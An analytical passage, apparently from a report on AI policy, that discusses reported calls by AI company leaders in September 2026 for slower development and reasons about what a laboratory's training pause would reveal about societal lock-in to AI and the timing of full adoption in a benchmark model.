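In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. SMARTmania also reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, went further, saying that companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination and that they could stop on their own.

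If a laboratory pauses training, that supports Irving's view that stopping is possible, and it might also suggest that lock-in is less likely than the benchmark assumes. If the laboratory soon resumes, a pessimist could conclude that commercial pressure makes any restraint temporary. An optimist could answer that a well-managed pause should end once the fault is fixed. To judge who is right, an observer would need to know whether the laboratory resumed because its safeguards had improved or because its rivals had kept going.

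Neither outcome provides much evidence about η, the probability of lock-in, because a laboratory can stop training new models while its customers keep using existing ones. A hospital that has reorganised its work around AI would be no less dependent on it during the pause.

A pause is better evidence about whether developers would stop improving a technology after it had proved harmful. If they did stop, full adoption would come forward to about year 32, as calculated earlier. But a short pause before any disaster is weak evidence that they would, because they would have to hold back permanently while locked-in customers were still asking for better versions.

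If AI stopped improving for a year while society kept learning about its risks, the best date for full adoption in the benchmark would be only about four months later. Evidence about whether users can stop using AI would matter far more. If trials showed that only a quarter of hospitals and banks would be unable to stop, instead of half, the best date would be more than nine years earlier.
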